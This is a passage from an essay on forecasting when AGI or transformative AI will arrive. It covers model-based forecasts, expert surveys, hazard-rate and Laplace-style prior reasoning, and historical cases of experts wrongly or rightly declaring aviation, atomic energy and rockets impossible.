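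The forecasters know this and don't simply report the model's predictions. In December 2025, Lifland's version of the model gave a median of late 2030. He moved this to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unnoticed mistakes and because it left out possible shortages of training data. His final forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of a date by mid-2027 and a 10 per cent chance of one after 2085. Kokotajlo felt intuitively that an automated coder was no more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model. He didn't trust it very much either, but he trusted it more than any other single method.

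Lifland's range is very wide for someone with a reputation for expecting AGI soon. He seems to take the uncertainty that Popper and Deutsch emphasise quite seriously. People are likely to quote his median of mid-2032, but he also sees a real chance that AGI is more than half a century away.

An automated coder would not by itself be transformative AI. In the model's later stages, AI acquires "research taste" (the ability to choose good research directions and learn from experiments), then automates AI research entirely, and finally matches the best human experts at almost every cognitive task. The group calls its translation from research ability to general ability very rough.

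### Asking AI researchers

Another way to get a date is to ask the people who build AI systems. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at the research project AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In total, 2,778 people responded, about 15 per cent of those contacted.

This survey produced the dates of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". The first term meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second meant the same for every occupation.

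Sarma and colleagues give both dates correctly, but they mix up the questions. The looser of their two definitions of high-level machine intelligence comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. They also say that full automation of labour requires businesses to deploy the machines, but respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption. So slow deployment should not account for any of the 69-year gap between the dates.

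The gap is very odd. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the same is true of every occupation. Full automation should therefore be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence. The most likely explanation for the gap is that people think differently when they picture a surgeon or a teacher than when they picture a list of tasks. It is hard to know which date, if either, better represents what the researchers believe.

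Experts' forecasts also depend on the form of the question. A survey can ask how likely something is by a certain year, or in which year the chance will reach 50 per cent. Someone with a settled view would give matching answers, but AI Futures Project notes that the two forms produced very different results in the 2023 survey. It concludes that most experts haven't thought much about forecasting AGI. That seems fair, because a person can be excellent at making neural networks more efficient without ever having considered which job will be automated last.

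The people who reply may also be unrepresentative. Fisher and Severini raise this concern about Müller and Bostrom's survey, which had a 31 per cent response rate. About 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run, and people who answer questions about AGI probably take it more seriously than those who don't. Bostrom relied on such surveys in *Superintelligence* when he concluded that human-level machine intelligence was likely by the middle of the century. The later survey drew on a much broader group, but its response rate was 15 per cent, so it could have a similar problem.

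Comparing surveys that ask the same question is more informative. AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave median dates of 2060 for high-level machine intelligence and 2164 for full automation of labour. In the 2023 survey, those dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, and the wording can't explain the change. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the shift is decent evidence that progress exceeded many researchers' expectations. But a median that moved 13 years in one year might move again, in either direction, so 2047 itself deserves little trust.

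### Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten steps

A probabilistic forecast can make early dates unlikely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give transformative AGI a 0.4 per cent chance of arriving by 2043. They wrote their essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges had put the chance between about 10 and 45 per cent. Sanders was working at OpenAI at the time, and both authors said they were optimistic enough about AI to spend their careers on it.

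They took the contest's question to mean that AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less must already be operating at large scale by 2043. Then they listed ten things that would have to happen, and estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the others above it had happened:

| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
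| AI can learn new skills faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| People build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
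| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% |

Multiplying all ten gives 0.4 per cent.

The lowest figure, for running costs, comes from another comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a brain performs between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations per second, and that computers are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient. They expect hardware to improve by a factor of 100 at most within 15 years, so AI would probably have to use a thousandth of the brain's computation, or less, to be cheap enough. They think this is unlikely but possible, because they are very unsure how much computation AGI needs.

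One objection is that multiplying a long list of probabilities nearly always gives a small number. Ten steps, each considered 80 per cent likely, give 11 per cent. You could make almost any future event look improbable by dividing the path to it into enough steps.

Small numbers are sometimes correct. If ten things must all happen and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, then 11 per cent is the right answer. The calculation goes wrong if it includes a step that people could get around, or if it treats the steps as more independent than they are. Suppose two steps each look 50 per cent likely on their own. Multiplying gives 25 per cent, but if the second step is 90 per cent likely given the first, the right answer is 45 per cent.

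Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this criticism, and admit that a framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They reply that their steps are general enough to cover many routes to AGI, and that they did adjust for dependence between the steps. For instance, they assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than ours. They also point out that dependence can lower the odds. Success in the early steps makes war more likely, because a country that saw a rival about to build AGI might start a war to prevent it.

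This is a good defence of the method, but a much weaker one of the final number. Halving the chance of failure at every step, so that a 60 per cent chance of success becomes 80, 16 becomes 58 and so on, raises the result from 0.4 per cent to 12. These are big changes, especially to the running costs, but the original estimates are hardly precise. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say the first two steps are hard to estimate. Errors at different steps might cancel out, but if the estimates are generally a bit too pessimistic, the error compounds across all ten steps.

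Allyn-Feuer and Sanders may be too pessimistic about how much AI can help. If people had the algorithms for AGI but couldn't yet run them cheaply, they would presumably use the expensive version to work on better chips and robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt this would make a big difference, because the energy efficiency of chips is already close to known physical limits. Davidson's feedback loop and the AI Futures model allow for much more acceleration, though mostly in software. This is probably the most important real disagreement between the early forecasts and the late ones.

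Forecasting 0.4 per cent also requires great confidence in the framework behind the number. Suppose you think there is a 90 per cent chance that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's calculation is sound, and that if it isn't, the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 is 20 per cent. Your overall figure should be about 2.4 per cent, six times theirs, and about 2 percentage points of it come from the possibility that they have made a mistake. Lifland also allowed for mistakes in his own model, but this moved his dates later. Doubts about a model generally move an extreme forecast towards the middle, whether it started too high or too low.

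Some of the apparent disagreement comes from forecasters using different definitions. An automated coder could arrive in 2030, and AI could take over most scientific research a few years later, without anyone producing cheap robots by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would then have been right, even though transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense might well have arrived.

### Planning with forecasts nobody fully trusts

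The medians in these forecasts range from 2028 for an automated coder to 2116 for the full automation of labour. A government can't simply average them, and Sarma and colleagues think it shouldn't try. They rate specific dates and forecasts of economic effects as the least reliable evidence on the subject. They have much more confidence in the growth of computing power and investment, and in the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates.

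They recommend that governments use AGI forecasts the way military planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible, would matter enormously and requires preparation. Similarly, a government could work out what it would do if AGI arrived in 2030 or in 2050, and start with whatever would be useful in both cases, such as hiring technical experts and learning to test advanced AI systems.

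Other decisions can wait for evidence, but the evidence needed depends on the decision. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a security problem as soon as it exists, even if the company that built it never sells it. Policies for workers can respond to actual job losses, but a government would have to prepare unemployment insurance and retraining in advance because they take years to set up.

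Sarma and colleagues also want governments to decide in advance what would make them reconsider their timelines. They suggest that the assumptions behind longer timelines would need revising if AI systems could complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automated more than half of AI research. They don't want these milestones to trigger a policy automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten many tests that their designers expected to last for years, but governments did not change course dramatically after any of these, and people tend to argue about what a milestone means even after AI has reached it.

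This advice is sensible, but it doesn't remove the need for probabilities. Sarma and colleagues accept that preparing for speculative futures takes resources from present problems, so a government has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to plan for and how much to spend on each. It would be strange to spend the same amount preparing for AGI by 2030 whether its chance was 0.1 per cent or 40 per cent. A rough probability is often enough, and nobody has to settle which of two forecasts is right if both would lead to the same plan. For example, an agency that needs five years to train its inspectors should probably start now whether it thinks the chance of needing them by 2032 is 10 per cent or 50 per cent.

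## From "eventually" to "by a given year"

An agency deciding whether to train AI inspectors by 2032 has no use for a forecast about the year 7000. But anyone who estimates how likely AGI is to arrive in each future year can calculate the chance that it arrives by any given year.

The *hazard rate* is the chance per year that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. If AGI has a hazard rate of 1/50, each year that begins without AGI has a 2 per cent chance of ending with it. The chance of getting through one year without AGI is then 98 per cent, and the chance of getting through ten is 0.98^10, or about 82 per cent. That leaves about an 18 per cent chance that AGI arrives within ten years.

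The rate may also change from year to year. Let *H*(*t*) be the sum of the yearly rates up to year *t*. Then, very nearly,

chance of arrival by year *t* = 1 − exp(−*H*(*t*)),

where exp(−*H*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power −*H*. Ten years at 1/50 give a total of 0.2, and the formula gives 18 per cent again. A total of 1 gives 63 per cent, and a total of 5 gives more than 99. Arrival is certain in the end only if the total grows without limit.

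Suppose Dana thinks the rate is 1/50 a year and Erik thinks it is 1/500. Over 5,000 years, Dana's total is 100 and Erik's is 10. Even Erik thinks there is only about a one in 22,000 chance that AGI won't arrive in that time, so both would call its eventual arrival practically certain. But Dana gives it an 18 per cent chance of arriving in the next ten years, while Erik gives it 2 per cent.

They could disagree even more if the rate were not constant. For someone to be 99 per cent sure of AGI within 5,000 years, the rate summed over that period must be about 4.6. If that total is spread evenly, the chance of AGI in the next decade is slightly under 1 per cent. But the whole 4.6 might fall within the next decade, or none of it might fall before the year 4000. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of AGI within 5,000 years could therefore give it any probability from 0 to 99 per cent in the next ten.

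### Three ways that waiting can fail

The total might not grow without limit, or there might be no rate to add up in the first place.

The simplest case is that AGI may be impossible. If Erik gives this a 10 per cent probability, he can give its eventual arrival a probability of at most 90 per cent. A long future gives people more time to succeed, but each year of failure should make him more confident that AGI is impossible, since failure is more likely if it is. Seventy years of failure would raise his 10 per cent only to about 11, because a wait that long is unsurprising even if AGI has a 1/500 chance of arriving each year. A thousand years of failure would raise it to 45 per cent.

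AGI might also be possible but have a hazard rate that falls too quickly for its arrival to be certain, perhaps because ideas get harder to find or people lose interest. Suppose the rate starts at 1/100 and falls by 2 per cent every year. The yearly rates over all future years then add up to 0.5, so the chance that AGI ever arrives is 39 per cent. About 35 percentage points of this come from the first century, and all later years add only 4.

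A falling rate doesn't always have this effect. If the yearly rate falls from 1/100 to 1/101, then 1/102 and so on, the sum of the rates grows without limit, and the chance that AGI has arrived reaches 99 per cent after about 10,000 years. After the first ten years this rate has fallen to 1/110, while the rate that falls by 2 per cent a year has reached about 1/122. Nobody could measure a difference that small, yet AGI is certain to arrive eventually under the first rate and more likely than not never to arrive under the second.

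The third possibility is that an event such as an irreversible collapse or a permanent ban ends the attempt first. Suppose AGI has a rate of 1/500 per year and such an event has a rate of 1/1000. AGI is then twice as likely as the other event in any year, so its chance of coming first is two thirds. A longer future doesn't raise that chance. One or the other will almost certainly have happened within about 1,500 years.

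With a rival ending, the speed of progress affects whether AGI ever arrives, as well as when. At Dana's rate of 1/50, AGI would come before the same rival ending 95 per cent of the time, compared with two thirds at Erik's rate. Someone who takes collapse seriously therefore can't estimate the chance that AGI eventually arrives without a view of how fast progress will be and how long the danger will last. If the rate of collapse fell to zero after 300 years, as it might if humanity survived a few dangerous centuries, Erik's figure would rise to about 80 per cent.

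The rival ending hardly matters to a forecast for the next ten years, which stays at about 2 per cent for Erik with or without it. It could matter a good deal over several decades, with a serious chance of regulation or war. Some forecasters set rival endings aside. The forecasting group Sentinel, for example, gave a median date of 2039 for superintelligence, on condition that no catastrophe occurs and neither governments nor companies slow AI down. If that condition had a 70 per cent chance of holding, the 50 per cent chance by 2039 would contribute only 35 percentage points to an unconditional forecast. Superintelligence might still arrive by 2039 despite a slowdown, but the conditional forecast doesn't cover that case.

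Conditional forecasts can be more useful than unconditional ones, because people choose whether to impose a ban. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government that is given a 20 per cent chance of some event learns little about whether its own actions would change that chance. They recommend asking how timelines would shift under different investment or diplomatic policies.

### Learning from years of failure

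Nobody knows AGI's hazard rate. Suppose a third person, Farah, thinks Dana and Erik are equally likely to be right. Her estimate of the chance of AGI in the first year is the average of theirs, 1.1 per cent. If 70 years then pass without AGI, she should trust Dana less, because a rate of 1/50 would probably have produced AGI by then. Her confidence in Dana's rate falls to 22 per cent, and her estimate for the next year falls to about 0.6 per cent, even though neither possible rate has changed.

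*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) applied this reasoning to every possible rate at once. Tom Davidson wrote it before he modelled AI speeding up AI research. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, usually treated as the start of AI research. Each year she learns how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing about what AI systems can do. By AGI he means programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson asks what she should have expected in 2021.

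Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains the basic model as a series of yearly attempts, each with the same unknown chance of success. By a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if you start with no idea what that chance is and then see *n* failures in a row, the next attempt has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success.

Applied to AI, Laplace's rule gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036. Davidson rejects this figure because of what the rule would have implied in 1956, which was a 50 per cent chance of AGI in the first year and 91 per cent within ten. It ignores the common-sense point that very ambitious projects rarely succeed immediately. So he replaces Laplace's starting chance of 1/2 with a much smaller one, *p*. After *n* failed years, the chance for the next year is

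1/(*n* + 1/*p*).

Davidson's central value for *p* is 1/300, which gives an even chance of AGI within the first 299 years. He counts 64 years without AGI up to the end of 2020, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/364, and the chance by the end of 2036 was about 4 per cent.

By the same count, there will have been 70 failed years if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026. The chance of failure in 2027 is then 369/370, in 2028 it is 370/371, and so on. When you multiply these fractions, each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The chance of no AGI in the 14 years to 2040 is therefore 369/383, so the chance that it arrives is 4 per cent. Over the next 5,000 years, the chance of no AGI is 369/5,369, so the chance that it arrives is 93 per cent.

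Changing the starting value of *p* affects the near forecast much more than the distant one. With *p* at 1/50, the chance of AGI is about 11 per cent by 2040 and 98 per cent within 5,000 years. With *p* at 1/1000, the figures are 1 per cent and 82 per cent. All three forecasters expect AGI eventually, but the most optimistic gives it about eight times the chance by 2040 that the most pessimistic does.

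Davidson concludes that decades of failure are a weak reason to expect a very long wait, because seventy failures lower a starting chance of 1/300 only to 1/370. Anyone whose forecast for 2036 is well below 5 per cent must either have thought from the beginning that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years or be relying on evidence that Davidson's method leaves out.

The choice of 1956 as the starting year also makes little difference when *p* is 1/300. Starting the count in 2000, roughly when a brain's worth of computing power first became affordable, raises the figure for 2036 from 4.2 to 4.8 per cent. Starting in 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers it to 0.2 per cent. But that gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year of modern research. When Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological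 progress, the figure is about 3 per cent.

### More effort, more chances

Counting calendar years ignores how much work people do in them. Davidson therefore tries two other definitions of an attempt: a 1 per cent increase in all the AI research done so far, and a 1 per cent increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. Both quantities were growing fast, so each year contained many attempts. His central estimate for 2036 rises to 8 per cent when he counts research and 15 per cent when he counts computation.

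Davidson's overall forecast averages these methods, with a 10 per cent initial probability that AGI is impossible. It gives AGI an 8 per cent chance of arriving by 2036 and a 20 per cent chance by 2100. His low estimates for those years are 1 and 5 per cent, and his high estimates are 18 and 35 per cent. He also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8 to 4.6 per cent.

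Counting research instead of years makes a surprising difference to forecasts for the distant future. Davidson supposes that the number of AI researchers grows until 2100 and then stays constant. From then on, each 1 per cent increase in total research takes longer than the one before. If the number of researchers had been growing by 4.3 per cent a year, there would be a 52 per cent chance that AGI had still not arrived after 5,000 years of effort, and a 41 per cent chance that it had not arrived after 1.2 million. If it had been growing about three times as fast, the figures would be 32 and 28 per cent. The chances of failure stay this high, even though research never stops and AGI is not assumed to be impossible, because the hazard rate falls so quickly that a further million years adds little.

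Even with calendar years, the distant forecast depends on an assumption that hardly affects the near one: how quickly a run of failures should lower the forecaster's estimate. If each failure counts double, which Davidson also finds plausible, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls only from 4.2 to 3.6 per cent, but the chance that AGI takes more than 5,000 years from 1956 rises from 6 to 17 per cent. He admits he has no strong intuitions about probabilities that far out. We can't tell from seventy years of data which assumption is right, so it's hard to be confident about "eventually".

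### Which projects AGI resembles

Almost everything in Davidson's forecast depends on *p*, and he chooses it by comparing AGI with four *reference classes*, which are groups of similar projects or events:

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Davidson's main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 if cautious, 1/50 if optimistic | He drew his examples from successful fields, and AGI may be harder |
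| Important technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | He puts very little trust in the exact numbers |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Few or no past technologies have had a comparable effect |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Proving a theorem may be nothing like building AGI |

Davidson considers the first class the most informative. It contains 11 achievements from fields such as physics, medicine and transport, which took a median of 75 years. But a list of successes can't show how often such efforts fail. He tries to correct for this in his cautious estimate, which gives a 25 per cent chance of success within a century. He finds mathematical conjectures the least relevant class, although they have the best data. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says that a reasonable person's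 numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

The academics who reviewed the work suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. They also suggested measuring how long a technology took to get from first idea to realisation, as with flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. If AGI belongs with these, *p* should be much lower. Davidson replies that no serious scientific field is now trying to turn lead into gold, whereas one is trying to build AGI, which most experts think is feasible. This is a good reason to put AGI in a more hopeful class than alchemy, but we can't infer from it how much more hopeful that class should be.

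A reader commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the introduction, pointed out that the same starting chance should apply to other technologies in these classes, such as mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality. If ten such technologies each had a 4 per cent chance of arriving within 16 years, we should expect 0.4 of them to arrive. That seems believable, though an absurd prediction would have made this a serious objection. With *p* at 1/50 we should expect more than one, and Davidson used the second class in his table to guard against predicting too many.

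Another comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* proposes treating the forecaster as a random member of a different class, everyone who ever takes an interest in when AGI will arrive. If that group keeps growing exponentially until AGI arrives, about half its members live within the last doubling, so AGI is probably close. But a forecaster in 1970 could have used the same argument to conclude that AGI was close. The argument also assumes that the growth ends because AGI arrives, when people might lose interest instead.

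A more basic complaint is that there was never a "first attempt" with a probability of its own. In a comment on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong reader calls the whole approach "useless" partly for this reason. Nobody could have built AGI in 1956. Davidson accepts this, and also tests models in which people have to complete several steps in order. These make success very unlikely at first, but after about 50 years their yearly chances come within a factor of two of the simple model's, provided that both give the same chance of success in the first century. So the exact chance for 1956 isn't important, but the judgement of how likely success seemed over a century or so is, and the objection about reference classes applies fully to that judgement.

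Davidson presents his probabilities as reasonable degrees of belief, the kind of probability that Deutsch rejects. He therefore can't claim that a forecaster who finds a different reference class more natural has made a mathematical mistake, and he encourages readers to put in their own numbers.

### A panel that answered both questions

Surveys often ask what year AGI will arrive, which leaves people who think it may never arrive without a good answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that split the question in two. In April and May 2026, its panel of AI scientists, economists and other experts first estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panelists would agree that AGI exists. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it did.

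The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. If it happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

AGI here meant a commercially available system that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. It could cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote in the same article gives a somewhat different definition, which refers to the top human performance.)

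The median of 2050 covers only the cases in which AGI arrives before 2100, so it does not mean that experts expect AGI by 2050. Multiplying the 80 per cent chance of arrival before 2100 by 50 per cent gives about a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The same calculation gives 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the overall chance would pass 50 per cent in the late 2050s.

These products are only a rough guide, because the median answer to each question may come from a different person. Imagine a panel of three:

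- The first expert gives AGI a 40 per cent chance before 2100 and, if it arrives, a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. That makes 20 per cent by 2050.
- The second gives 80 per cent and 30 per cent, which makes 24.
- The third gives 95 per cent and 90 per cent, which makes about 86.

Multiplying the median answers to the two questions, 80 and 50 per cent, gives 40 per cent, but the median expert's actual estimate for 2050 is 24 per cent. Getting the right figure requires multiplying each person's answers first and then taking the median. Even that would give the chance that most panelists *agree* AGI exists, and they might recognise it late or never agree.

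Subject to that caution, the panel's figures imply a constant hazard rate of about 1/46 a year, which gives an 80 per cent chance by 2100. The same rate gives about 25 per cent by 2039, 41 per cent by 2050 and 57 per cent by 2065, reasonably close to the products above. That rate is about eight times the 1/370 from Davidson's simplest model. His definition of AGI is stricter in some ways, but the more important difference is probably that the panelists could consider what AI systems can already do, which he deliberately ignored.

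The panel's 80 per cent is still a dated forecast, with a deadline 74 years away. One panelist might give that answer because she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AGI is impossible. Another might think AGI is certain to come but has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in the twenty-second century or later. They would give the Institute the same answer, even though only the first thinks AGI might never arrive.

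## How claims of impossibility and dated forecasts have fared

We can judge how far to trust the panel's 80 per cent figure, or a claim that transformative AI will never arrive, partly by how similar claims have turned out. People who think it rash to call transformative AI impossible often cite experts who dismissed aeroplanes, atomic energy or space rockets shortly before others developed them. These stories are mostly true, but the original texts are more complicated than the popular versions, in ways that affect what we can learn from them.

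### Aeroplanes

On 7 October 1903 Samuel Langley, secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, tested a piloted flying machine over the Potomac River, and it fell into the water immediately after launch. Two days later the *New York Times* editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* suggested that a machine that really flew might take between one million and ten million years to develop. The Wright brothers made their first powered flight 69 days after the editorial appeared.

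The most famous failed denial of flight, a New York Times editorial of October 1903, was a forecast that a flying machine might take one to ten million years to develop. That is far more time than anyone in the debate about AI allows, yet the Wright brothers flew 69 days later. If flight had the same chance of arriving each day until it happened, with an average wait of a million years, the chance of it arriving within 69 days was about one in five million.

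The editorial's figures came from a comparison with birds. Its writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. For a machine, the writer raised these figures to one million and ten million years, apparently because a bird keeps trying to fly while a machine is only passive matter. Chalmers's evolutionary argument for AI makes the opposite assumption, that people will work much faster than evolution because they can plan. His reasoning would have done better in the case of flight. But the editorial is partly a joke (its writer suggests that Langley's pilot wore a cork jacket to keep warm), so it is probably a mistake to treat it as a considered forecast.

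Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quotes Simon Newcomb, one of the most respected American astronomers of his time, as claiming that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machines, and known forms of force" could make a practicable machine for flying long distances. The word "known" left room for discoveries, but the claim still ruled out every combination of existing parts, including those he hadn't thought of. The Wrights used wood, cloth and a petrol engine, all of which were known, and by 1905 they had flown 24 miles without landing.

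His reputation also made it harder for people to believe that the Wrights had flown. According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, many Americans dismissed reports of the flights because eminent scientists had argued that such flights were impossible. Some of the brothers' acquaintances avoided the subject out of embarrassment.

### Atomic energy

The physicist Ernest Rutherford made a similar, sound qualification about atomic energy. In September 1933 he told a scientific meeting in Leicester that hopes of using this energy were "moonshine", but in the version given by Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) in *Nuclear Fission*, he limited the remark to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge.

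Most newspaper readers never saw that limit. The version in *The Times* of London, reproduced by Today in Science History, dismisses anyone who expects power from "transformation of these atoms". In *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), *Nature*'s account of the meeting, a reporter signing as "A. F." called such expectations "the merest moonshine". The *Otago Daily Times* in New Zealand printed a still stronger version, *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), under the words "A theory exploded". But Rutherford's biographer A. S. Eve quotes him as saying that we were "not likely ever" to get commercially valuable energy from atoms, so he may have been more pessimistic than the careful version suggests.

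Rutherford's reasoning was sound for the process he had in mind, and nobody has built a power station that uses it. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, two physicists in his laboratory, had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but as Badash and colleagues explain, only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. If the machine gave each proton a million electronvolts, the experimenters put in nearly six million times as much energy as they got out.

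Leo Szilard, a physicist who had recently fled Germany, was in London when he read about the speech and thought of a different process. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each new neutron could split another nucleus, and the reaction would sustain itself without a machine firing particles at it. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates this idea to 12 September 1933, the day after Rutherford spoke. Szilard didn't know which element would work, and his first candidate, beryllium, was wrong. Chemists in Berlin found at the end of 1938 that neutrons could split uranium, and the first chain reaction took place on 2 December 1942.

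Newcomb and Rutherford both denied only what could be done with existing knowledge. Newcomb was wrong because existing knowledge was nearly enough. Rutherford was right in this limited sense, because the chain reaction needed a discovery that nobody had made in 1933. But that discovery came only five years later, so his denial gave listeners very little idea of how long they would have to wait.

Badash and colleagues are especially useful because they collected hopes for atomic energy as well as denials from the four decades before 1939. In 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether radium would soon light our bicycle lamps. By 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy was describing the earth as a storehouse of explosives that might need only a detonator. This makes Deutsch's example of nuclear power in 1900 a little less convincing, because people began speculating about atomic energy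 almost as soon as they knew about radioactivity, although they had no idea how to release it. In January 1933 Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, inspired a headline saying that science was ready to harness a "vast force".

The pessimists were just as distinguished. A newspaper reported in 1934 that Albert Einstein considered efforts to release atomic energy fruitless. Niels Bohr, a leading expert on the nucleus, said in January 1936 that the goal seemed more remote the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions. Fission was discovered less than three years later. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane correctly predicted that people would eventually succeed, but wrongly expected them to travel to the Moon first.

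The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that people would inevitably control atomic energy, perhaps in the near future and perhaps after a century. He was right, and people now make the same kind of claim about AI, predicting that something will happen eventually without saying when. But a reader in 1922 had no obvious way of knowing that Vernadsky would be right and Bolton wrong. Even a reader who believed Vernadsky couldn't tell whether to expect atomic energy in 1942 or 2022.

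In 1934 the physicist Lev Landau made a more helpful claim. He thought that atomic energy looked like science fiction if physicists relied on charged particles, but that they would be "all set" if somebody found a reaction that was started by neutrons and released more of them. He gave no date or probability, but anyone who remembered his remark in early 1939, when physicists were asking whether splitting uranium released spare neutrons, would have known how much the answer mattered.

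### Rockets

The third standard example is a *New York Times* editorial of 13 January 1920 about Robert Goddard, an American physicist who had suggested that a rocket could reach the Moon. The blog post *In 1920 The New York Times Didn't Understand Vacuums* reprints the editorial in full. The writer thought rockets need air to push against, and mocked Goddard for seeming to lack "the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools".

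A rocket moves forward because it throws gas backward, which works in a vacuum. This follows from a law Isaac Newton published in 1687. Goddard had confirmed it by experiment in 1915, as Astronomy's *Jan. 13, 1920* (2026) recounts. The newspaper printed a correction in July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 took off for the Moon, which Gizmodo calls the greatest newspaper correction ever.

People who retell this story usually leave out the editorial's last paragraph, where the writer concedes that a rocket might reach the Moon if it left the atmosphere fast enough and was aimed well. So this writer didn't say "never" either. The main mistake was about physics that experts had understood for over two centuries, so it is evidence of hasty journalism and very little evidence about whether experts can foresee discoveries.

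### The denials that nobody collects

Stories about mistaken claims of impossibility are a biased sample, because people rarely retell the cases where such a claim was right. For example, in 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines, and about 250 years later there is still no such machine.

If experts declare 100 ideas impossible and are right about 90, an author can still fill a chapter with the other ten, and readers may conclude that experts who say "impossible" are usually wrong. People also forget failed promises, such as Bolton's radium bicycle lamps, which hardly anyone has heard of, more easily than mistaken claims of impossibility, such as Newcomb's famous one.

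Even a complete record of denials would still be a poor guide to how reliable they are, because a claim without a deadline can usually be settled in only one way. "Nobody will ever build a flying machine" was proved false in 1903, but no event could have proved it true. So almost all the denials that events have settled are failures, however good the experts were. "Someone will build it some day" has the opposite problem, because events can prove it right but it can't fail while there are people left to keep trying. If we counted only settled cases, the record of such claims would be nearly perfect, and it would support a forecast of teleportation as strongly as one of AGI.

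To test impossibility claims fairly, you would need to fix a period in advance. You might, for example, list everything that leading scientists called impossible in 1900 and count how many of those things people had done by 2000. The famous cases show that a distinguished expert with a plausible argument can be completely wrong that something will never happen, but they don't show how often this occurs.

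These cases also suggest which denials to distrust. Newcomb had no general principle that ruled out flying machines, as conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion, and birds could already fly. Human-level AI seems closer to flight than to perpetual motion, since human brains already do what the machine would have to do. But the support for this comparison comes from arguments about brains and physics, and would be just as strong without mistaken denials like the newspaper attack on Goddard.

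### Ninety-five predictions about AI

Dated forecasts should be easier to check, because they have deadlines. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong explains in *AI timeline prediction data* that some of these needed interpretation. "During this century" could mean a range of dates or a deadline, and when he decided that a statement gave a range, he used the midpoint. The collection includes his own guess, made in 2007, that human-level AI would arrive in 2207. He counted it as a non-expert's prediction and no longer believed it.

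Armstrong and Sotala reported that:

- experts contradicted one another considerably,
- the most common prediction, from experts and others alike, was that AI was 15 to 25 years away,
- and experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like old predictions that had already failed.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to how Armstrong and Sotala had built and read a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. The comparison had attracted a lot of attention because it suggested that AI researchers know nothing useful about when AI will come. Correcting it removes one reason for thinking that experts predict AI no better than anyone else, but it doesn't show that they predict it well.

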